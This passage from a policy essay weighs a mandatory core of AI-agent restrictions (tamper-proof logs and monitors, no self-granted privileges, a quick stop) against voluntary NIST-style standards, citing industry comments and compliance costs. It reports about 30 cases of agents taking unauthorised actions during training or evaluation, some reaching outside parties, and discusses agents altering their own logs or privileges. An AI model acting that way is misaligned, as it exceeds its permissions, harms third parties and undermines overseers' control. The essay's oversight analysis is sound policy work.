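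BSA, which represents software companies, argued for caution on the grounds that agents behave unpredictably and switch between tools, which makes fixed, rule-based controls difficult. This is a good objection to a rule such as P1 and to rules about long sequences of steps, but a poor one to P2, because a cap can be enforced without predicting what the agent will propose.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident don't suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The October practices addressed part of this complaint. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction. Definitions appear easier to agree on than prohibitions, probably because a definition doesn't by itself restrict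 anyone.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary standards. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises support for open protocols, research into how agents prove their identity, and guidelines to inform standards written by industry. The initiative doesn't list actions that agents may not take.

### The case for a small mandatory core

A government could make a few restrictions compulsory and leave the rest to operators. The October practices protect logs and monitors from the agent and call for a way to stop it quickly. The Five Eyes guidance includes similar protections and adds that an agent may not change its own privileges. A core of these three requirements would avoid most of the difficulties of a common list, because every deployment has permissions, a record of actions and some way to end a session, whatever its sector or the names of its tools. An email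 assistant or a hospital's scheduling agent would not normally need to edit its own log.

The main argument for making restrictions compulsory is that a missing restriction often harms people other than those who left it out. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October 2026 in which agents at four laboratories took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating such an agent at the time. They had no contract in which to demand a restriction. An operator that weighs only its own costs tends to spend too little on preventing such harm, and one that spends more may lose customers to a faster, cheaper rival. A rule that covers both would remove that disadvantage.

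These cases support requiring some restrictions but don't show that this core is the right one. According to the same article, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Protecting the logs would have helped investigators afterwards, but a network limit would have been more likely to prevent the harm. Network limits are harder to standardise because each task needs access to different destinations. The restrictions that are easiest to agree on may therefore not prevent the most damage.

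### The case against

Fixed compliance costs are higher per customer for small companies. If compliance requires a $50,000 annual audit, a vendor with 100,000 customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with 100 customers pays $500. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance designed around the resources of the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. Exempting small developers would lower their costs, but their agents can empty a bank account as easily as a large vendor's can.

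TechNet, a technology trade association, told NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place", Cybersecurity Dive reports. The recent history of approval prompts supports this concern. A law written in early 2026 might well have required a person to approve every risky command. In August, Anthropic instead made a classifier the default in Claude Code. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier catches far more dangerous commands than human testers do. Such a law could have kept the less effective method in place.

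The danger is smaller for a rule that states a required result. Least privilege has remained useful since 1975 because Saltzer and Schroeder didn't tie it to a particular mechanism. A rule such as "The agent can't alter its log" would leave an operator free to use a separate account, another machine or a method not yet invented.

TechNet prefers performance standards, and cites aviation, where regulators set outcomes according to risk without prescribing a design. This works best where an inspector can measure the outcome. Showing that an agent's gate has a very low miss rate takes tens of thousands of tests without a miss, which a small developer might find more expensive than following a specific technical rule. By contrast, an inspector can check in minutes whether an agent's account can write to a log file.

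**Advantage to large vendors.** A standard that adopts one company's design gives that company a head start, because everyone else has to build to it. Wallsten and Oh Lam consider agent identity the clearest example, since several respondents promoted their own systems as the foundation. They don't think any firm could currently dictate the whole framework, because many companies compete at different layers of the technology. Their concern would apply to a compulsory format. Competitors may freely use Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has a permissive open-source licence, but Microsoft would still have the most experience with it. A core that specifies results and leaves the format open largely avoids this problem.

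Developers may have to follow a standard even if it is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to demand compliance. The National Law Review makes a similar prediction about the October practices. If that happens, a small developer might have to guess which of the Five Eyes agencies' 100 or more recommendations an insurer will insist on. Three compulsory requirements would be easier to understand, though insurers could still demand the other recommendations.

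The case is strongest for a short core of restrictions that states required results and applies to agents that can affect people other than their operator. Justifying a longer list would require evidence of how many incidents each restriction would have prevented, which nobody has yet collected. Reporting rules could help supply this evidence. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If such reports stated which restriction was missing or had failed, legislators could base a longer list on actual incidents, though reports from military suppliers would reveal little about email assistants.
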